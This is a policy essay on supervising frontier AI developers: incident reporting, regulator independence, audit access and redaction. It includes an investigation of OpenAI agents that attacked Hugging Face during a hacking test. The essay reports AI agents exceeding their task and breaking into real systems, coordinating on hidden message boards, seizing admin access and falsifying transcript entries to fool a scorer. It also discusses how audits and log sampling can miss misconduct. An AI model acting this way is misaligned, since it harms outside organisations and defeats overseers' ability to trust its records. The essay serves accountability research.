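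Lawyers could dispute whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 met each part of this definition. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the first public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. METR's later finding that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts makes deception easier to argue. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

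Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. But Snow could still be right because of the condition about catastrophe.

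Under this definition, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe has grown, and it does so before anyone outside knows about the event. A developer that does not want to report can honestly conclude that it is unsure. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt.

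The EU's code of practice is closer to this. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, although the dispute over the research exemption leaves it unclear whether this requirement covers tests. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a developer's AI system enters someone else's computers without permission. Engineers can usually establish that from network records without deciding what the model intended.

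The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. A broader duty could produce many reports. According to Duball, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had notified 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models. That number is manageable for one company, but the supervisor's staff have to read the reports and recognise the few that matter.

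### Staff and independence

Before the new powers took effect, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the code's drafting expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, which would mean roughly three to eight staff for each. The American aviation regulator had 34 inspectors and engineers overseeing Boeing alone in 2023, and still missed the confusing instructions behind the door plug failure.

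The small number of staff matters because many of the Commission's powers depend on technical skill. For example, it takes experienced researchers to notice from a model's test results that a test was too easy. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results itself. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the Commission still needs staff who can judge their work.

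A supervisor also needs independence, because even a well-staffed one can be ordered to ignore problems. The US Commerce Department's AI safety division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is meant to be independent. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

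The White House has good reasons to want prompt news of a dangerous model, and an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone changed a test result. But the White House also negotiated the voluntary framework with developers and has an interest in showing that it works. If CAISSI found that a company had broken its commitments, outsiders could not be sure that CAISSI's staff felt free to say so. Publishing the dates and subjects of staff contacts with the White House would help, as would requiring staff to send their findings to Congress and the White House at the same time.

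The EU has this problem too. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. When officials want to fine an American company, their colleagues may prefer to wait until after a trade deal.

Supervisors also recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves are not evidence of bias, and a supervisor that refused to hire from industry would have trouble finding anyone who understood the records. A reasonable compromise is to make officials wait before they may work for a company they have examined, provided the public salary is high enough for people to accept the wait.

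### The case against wider powers

Opponents of wider powers often object first to the burden of reporting, which would be especially disruptive if a company had to write a long report while still trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full account after the incident. For less urgent matters, they favour regular reports over a separate report for each event. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office recognise federal rules that are at least as strict (Counsel Stack), so that developers need not report the same incident twice.

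Size thresholds protect small firms from most of the cost. A 20-person company that adapts an existing model for dentists has no obligations under the three state laws. The EU caps fines for suppliers of high-risk systems at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the cap is the lower of the two.

A revenue threshold can miss a young company that has raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but sold almost nothing. California deals with this by applying its incident-reporting rule to every developer above its computing threshold, regardless of revenue, and reserving the more demanding duties for large firms. This division is sensible because filing a notice takes little work and a new company's model can do as much damage as an established one's.

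Some reporting duties can make companies less careful. A developer that must hand over a summary of any risk assessment it carries out can avoid the duty by carrying out fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose setting a minimum standard for the assessments and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports, so that those that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage. Without a minimum standard, this is a strong objection to such reporting duties.

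Companies also worry that sharing records will expose their secrets. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the EU's rules require outside experts to have adequate security before the Commission appoints them. But Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, which could keep a warning from federal security officials able to act on it.

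Another objection is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *Trust but Verify* accepts that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a good reason to be cautious about detailed technical requirements, but a weaker reason to oppose access to records, because lawmakers need evidence of what goes wrong to write better rules.

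A government could also misuse its powers, for example by sending a company excessive requests because its chief executive had criticised the president. The law can help prevent this by requiring the government to state the purpose of each demand, as the Commission must, and by letting a court reject a demand unrelated to that purpose before the company has to comply. Thresholds and confidentiality do not prevent this kind of misuse.

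## What auditors may see and who controls their findings

The EU's AI Office had only about 40 people working on AI safety when it gained its new powers, so outside experts will probably do much of the detailed checking. Their reports will be useful only if the experts can see more than a developer would choose to show them and can publish findings the developer dislikes. In late 2026, developers and auditors were still arguing over both access and publication.

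### From a public product to the people who built it

Anyone can audit a public product by asking it questions. Deeper access requires the developer's consent or legal authority. The table illustrates each kind of access using the fictional office assistant that falsely claimed to have checked spreadsheets.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
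| Public product | Ask questions, with the product's instructions and filters in place | It sometimes claims to have made checks that it skipped |
| Direct connection to the model | Run thousands of questions automatically, without the product's instructions | The instructions are not the main cause |
| Word probabilities and internal activity | See how likely each word was, and the numbers the model computed on the way to it | Possible signs that a claim is false |
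| Weights and checkpoints | Compare versions, or retrain the model | The habit appeared between weeks 2 and 4 |
| Training data and records | Read the tasks, scoring programs and test results | The scoring program rewarded the false claim |
| Internal documents and interviews | Ask who knew what, and when | Whether anyone had noticed, and who approved the release |

The first two kinds are black-box access. Researchers often call access to word probabilities grey-box, and access to all the internal activity or the weights white-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only ask it questions did not.

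An auditor does not always need every kind. The nurse's refused loan, for example, could be explained without looking at the model's internal activity.

Outside evaluators have had very different amounts of access, even at the same company. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests for ten business days.

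In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic plans to accept more of these embedded evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing.

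### How much confidence an audit can give

The phrase "independently audited" can describe either a ten-day test or months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
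| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
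| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to expose deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, for example, an auditor might report that a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with nerve agents under stated test conditions. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check whether staff use a version without those safeguards, who can switch them off, and how well the company protects the weights from theft.

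Brundage and colleagues say that technical and organisational obstacles hinder audits at the top two levels. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the developer had no undeclared training runs and that customers were using the same model the auditor had tested. Sealed hardware and current estimates of chip use can't yet establish this for the largest models. The field also needs many more qualified auditors and a way to accredit them.

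Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they may gain from a larger market for audits. But the levels it proposes make it harder to oversell an audit, because auditors would have to state in their reports how much they had taken on trust.

They also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, so a March approval of the bank's lending system would have expired with the April changes. Automated monitoring could detect such changes, and auditors could return less often to examine things that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture.

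### An experiment on what more access buys

Auditors need access to the model, enough data from it and enough computing to analyse that data, but developers and auditors argue mostly about access. Goyal and colleagues measured what each resource contributes. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the model each probe could access, how much data it had and how large it was, using size as a measure of computing. They ran each combination 64 times.

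A neural network processes information in layers, each passing numbers to the next. The probes first received only the model's answer, then the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different question as the real one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
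| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First visible layer adds 0.13 to the score |
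| Effect of more data | Error falls by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Each score for manipulation and lies is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

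For fairness, data and computing mattered most. The classifiers made yes-or-no decisions about invented people in two groups, and the probe estimated the gap between the groups' average results. The model's answers already contain those results, so the main difficulty is getting enough answers. Suppose a bank refuses about half the applicants in each of two groups. With 50 test applications per group, chance alone will typically move the measured gap by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, the figure falls to about one point. A supervisor who suspects discrimination should probably demand more test queries before arguing over access to the model's weights.

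Detecting **manipulation** required deeper access. The simulated developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input that had the opposite result. A dishonest bank could likewise send an auditor a similar applicant's approval in place of the nurse's refusal. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Access to the raw score helped, as did access to the layers nearest the output and the input, probably because it is harder to find a substitute that matches at every stage. Even with this access, an auditor would make many mistakes, since the average detection score was 0.69.

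**For lies**, access to one internal layer improved detection substantially. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which models had instructions to deceive, and counted a reply as a lie if the model wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the probes scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, they scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, they scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

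These detectors worked much less well on lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one type of lie, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, apparently because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the training examples.

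Most of the models in the experiment were also tiny, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and many of the results are the best of 64 attempts. An auditor of a real company would have none of these advantages. Most importantly for supervision through records, the experiment did not test logs or internal documents. In the nurse's case, the edited instructions would probably be more useful than thousands of queries. Goyal and colleagues note that their method could be extended to logs and documents, which would help lawmakers decide what records to demand.

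### How many records an auditor should read

An auditor can't read every log, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a breach, so that any randomly chosen record has a 0.999 chance of being clean. The chance of finding at least one breach among 3,000 records is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The result is about 95 percent, whether the firm holds a million records or a billion. If the auditor finds nothing, breaches probably affect fewer than one record in 1,000, but there may still be some. To have the same chance of finding breaches that affect one record in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 records. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for very rare disasters. For those, auditors need to search for particular warning signs, such as an agent that connects to an unfamiliar computer.

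The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of agent records, groups of three readers spotted only 37 percent of the changes. At that detection rate, an auditor who checked 3,000 records would have a 67 percent chance of finding a breach, and would need to check about 8,100 for a 95 percent chance.

Small samples offer much weaker protection. The EU's code of practice requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant safety test. If one response in 100 is dangerous, five samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it usually should.

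All these figures are meaningless if the firm picks the records. From a million records containing 1,000 breaches, a firm could easily choose 3,000 clean ones, and the auditor would find no breaches however carefully it read them. The firm could get the same result by deleting the breaches before the auditor chooses, or by learning in advance which records the auditor wants.

To prevent this, the firm could give the supervisor a fingerprint of its complete log before the audit. The auditor would then draw random record numbers and check that each record matched the fingerprint. The draws should cover the whole period, because reading every record from three random days out of 100 would miss a breach confined to a single day 97 percent of the time.

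### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters threatens the evaluators' independence (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). A developer can pick an evaluator with a friendly reputation and drop one that causes trouble.

Some developers also pay their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to need the fee, but it has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it sells services built on Anthropic's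 models under a partnership announced in December 2025.

METR relies on donations instead of fees, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on their goodwill, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse to give METR access again. METR acknowledged this risk in its November assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

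Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't choose the auditor with the weakest terms. These rules would help, but a central fund that pays auditors and assigns them to developers would address conflicts of interest more directly. Pollution audits in Gujarat became far more accurate under a system that combined central payment, random assignment and repeat checks.

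Random assignment works only if enough people are qualified to audit. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. With so few qualified evaluators, a supervisor might have to start by choosing from a short approved list.

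### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

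Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that this lasted until at least 5 October, although one of the two people thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, their findings and what they publish. New evaluators, however, must let Anthropic review and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve entire reports, but normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any extensive cuts.

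The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but the companies confirmed in their replies that they keep some control. Anthropic's rule for new firms is especially worrying because they have less experience to draw on when challenging an objection than established firms do, and more to lose if Anthropic never invites them back.

Some kinds of company control over an auditor's findings are more harmful than others. An auditor should let a company correct factual errors, since auditors can misunderstand an unfamiliar system. Redaction is riskier, but readers can see that something is missing if the auditor marks the gap. Editing is worse because it can leave no trace. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The power to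 block a whole report is worse still, because the public might never learn that an audit took place.

### The redacted evidence in METR's assessment

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows that some information can remain unpublished even when auditors have generous access. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for 11 weeks ending on 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

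METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

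The missing evidence matters because the published figures are so uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the test scores, Anthropic's progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check why METR settled on these figures, so they have to trust its judgment.

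Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. The company has said that embedded evaluators should monitor this division. The cancellation shows how weak voluntary access is, since Anthropic could withdraw part of it midway through the work. It is not evidence that the check would have embarrassed the company, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

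Still, METR used its access to correct the public record. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

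In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. An auditor who had seen only the public version would have had much less basis for that criticism, so a redacted audit can be far better than none.

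### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers fear that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, which they could do without copying any files. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch embedded teams and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other developers. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has good reason to accept that argument.

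The same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person who knew of earlier dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, how quickly AI improves Anthropic's algorithms is valuable to competitors and central to judging whether people can keep control of the process. The company making the redactions also has an interest in protecting its reputation and share price, so its own judgment can't settle whether it removed something for that reason or to protect a trade secret.

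Evaluators already take precautions against leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce accidental leaks, but evaluators who leave still know what they learned.

A ban on individuals working at two developers at once seems reasonable, provided their organisation can still send different people to each. Banning whole organisations would waste scarce expertise and stop evaluators from comparing several developers' methods, which could help them recognise when one is taking unusual risks. Having company staff constantly observe evaluators is a worse idea because employees would be less likely to speak openly in interviews. The company could restrict which files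 leave the building without listening to every conversation.

### Protecting secrets without hiding findings

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. These tools would need testing on files with known problems, because a summary could omit the most important fact. On-site reading is simpler and available now. It helps prevent documents from being copied, but auditors could still disclose what they remember.

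They also recommend publishing a summary or redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would improve on METR's arrangement if the regulator could check that the summary was fair and act on findings withheld from the public. The regulator would need a legal right to the full report, because otherwise a developer could give the public a short summary and the government nothing more. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, would be a good chance to test such a right.

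Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, would probably not be satisfied with confidential reports. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and they need to see one another's evidence to develop one. A supervisor can learn from a confidential report what one evaluator thinks, but other scientists can't check the reasoning for mistakes.

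Cotra's argument is convincing for test methods, results and the reasoning that connects them to a conclusion. It is weaker for details that would help someone build a weapon or copy a training method. Delayed release could reduce the conflict over commercial secrets, since many in AI lose value within a year or two. A contract could require the developer to release evidence redacted for commercial reasons after 18 months, unless an independent reviewer agreed to a longer delay. That would be too late to influence the original decision, but researchers could check whether the auditor had been right.

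Someone other than the developer also needs to settle disputes over redactions. The developer could mark a passage for redaction and state whether publishing it would expose personal data, help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. If the auditor disagreed, a neutral reviewer could read the passage and decide within, say, ten working days. In the meantime, the auditor would publish the main findings, along with the number of redactions and the stated reasons.

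These reviewers could work for an industry body like the FINRA-style watchdog that the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July 2026. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, and it can fine or expel them, but the SEC must approve its rules. A similar body for AI could write standard audit contracts, collect a compulsory levy from developers and use the money to pay the auditors it assigns.

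FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dominate it. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten members, and losing one large developer's support could threaten its budget and political backing. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit closer to the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

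A PCAOB-style body could better protect auditors from the companies they examine, because it would not have to represent developers as members. It would still need developers' technical advice about which details were truly secret, but developers should not vote on which auditor examines them, how much the auditor earns or which findings stay in the report.

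## Tracing an incident to those responsible

OpenAI kept transcripts of most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and later let outside researchers read them. The case therefore shows how much an investigation can establish with extensive records but no legal powers.

### The attack

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, break into a practice program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of text as proof. Unintended flaws in the test made the specified break-in impossible for between 30 and 40 percent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. On 11 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking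 for clues about how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

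On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Cotra has argued that evidence about AI risk should be public. OpenAI planned one two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they reported gaps in the data.

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They had already seen some of these. In total, they read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

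The second method of selection was much better, because a search for known signs of an attack tends to miss whatever the company has not yet recognised. The investigators were also able to check the result by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

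The three investigators had too much text to read unaided, so they used AI agents, with free access from OpenAI worth about $400,000. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. At three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one transcript would take a person 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of them would take about 100 working years.

The AI readers were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check fully. The readers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often described the attackers' conduct too charitably. METR did not catch its readers lying but was not confident it would have noticed. A future team could reduce this risk by using another developer's model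 for part of the work and adding transcripts with known misconduct to measure how much the readers miss.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
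- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the published report noted it.

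### What the agents did, and what they falsified

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but argued that it would help the others.

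At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false entries about what an agent had done or what result it had received. The false entries METR found were all small trials and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read them.

The true share may be higher, because the AI readers missed some false entries that the investigators knew about, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. But the agents showed little tendency to falsify their written reasoning, and often stated their intentions openly there. An investigator with only a list of actions would have had much more trouble recognising the false entries.

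Agents could probably have deleted or altered messages on the message board too, because by 19 July they had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held them. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed anything important but could not rule it out. If a fingerprint of the messages had been lodged outside OpenAI on 13 July, it would have been possible to check whether those messages had changed since then.

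### How far up the chain the records led

The chain used earlier for the nurse's refused loan has six links, from the harmful event to the duty breached. METR's investigation covered the first two well but did not reach the last three.

| Link | Did the investigation reach it? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Yes | The full extent of the damage |
| Action in the log | Mostly | Nearly a tenth of the activity on the message board; exact times |
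| System version and settings | Partly | Some details of the main model's training; a chance to rerun it |
| What people knew from earlier tests | No | Which warnings staff had seen, and when |
| Person who approved | No | Who allowed the test to run under these conditions |
| Duty breached | No | Which laws or company policies applied |

The harmful event was clear from Hugging Face's records, but for several days nobody at OpenAI had matched these with OpenAI's records. Tracing the agents' actions took more work because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. The investigators estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

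The **system version** was an unreleased research model for about 95 percent of the attacking agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the kind of experiment that traced the fictional office assistant's false claims to a faulty reward. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in. The investigators could not pursue this because their scope excluded how training had caused the behaviour.

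The most important missing evidence for deciding who was to blame is what people knew from earlier tests. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It also told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the main message board on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI may have learned both facts only afterwards, by searching its logs. An investigator would need dated alerts and internal messages to establish whether anyone noticed at the time.

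No public record identifies **the person who approved** the test. OpenAI was not releasing anything, so the relevant approval was the decision to start an experiment. None of METR's seven questions covered who had made decisions, or OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned remedies. The **duty breached** was unclear, because lawyers disagreed about whether California's frontier AI law or the EU's AI Act covered the attack at all.

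### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 old test runs, which began on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

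Nobody could have investigated these break-ins without the old transcripts, because there was no complaint to start from. A small audit would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

The transcripts made it possible to trace the incident to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Because of it, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. The transcripts also showed how each model reacted to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

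Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem, an engineering practice in which staff study a failure without looking for someone to punish. This approach is generous to Irregular and probably encourages engineers to speak up, but an outsider can't tell from the statement whose job it was to check the internet connection.

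This was also Anthropic's account of its own mistakes. When Anthropic published the account, it was discussing an outside review in which METR would be able to see all the transcripts and query the models involved. At OpenAI, METR had not been able to query the main model.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The case dated from January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum the EU will require for high-risk systems, could already have lost the evidence.

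### The argument over METR's terms

Critics thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. They objected that the dates covered by the investigation excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and that its questions did not cover why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a pattern. Some said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the investigators back. In their view, OpenAI gained credit for openness while avoiding the scrutiny that an airline or aircraft maker faces after a crash.

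METR defended the arrangement in its report. OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered requests for more. The investigators thought this set an excellent precedent. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected their judgment while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions.

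The investigation was worth doing. Without it, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, and might not have learned that some had falsified their transcripts. But it also set a precedent, and other developers may ask for the same terms. If every developer chose the dates, agreed the questions with investigators and withheld the main model, outsiders could describe many incidents in detail but would be unable to explain them.

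METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR supports this proposal partly with 44 incidents it documented in May, in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

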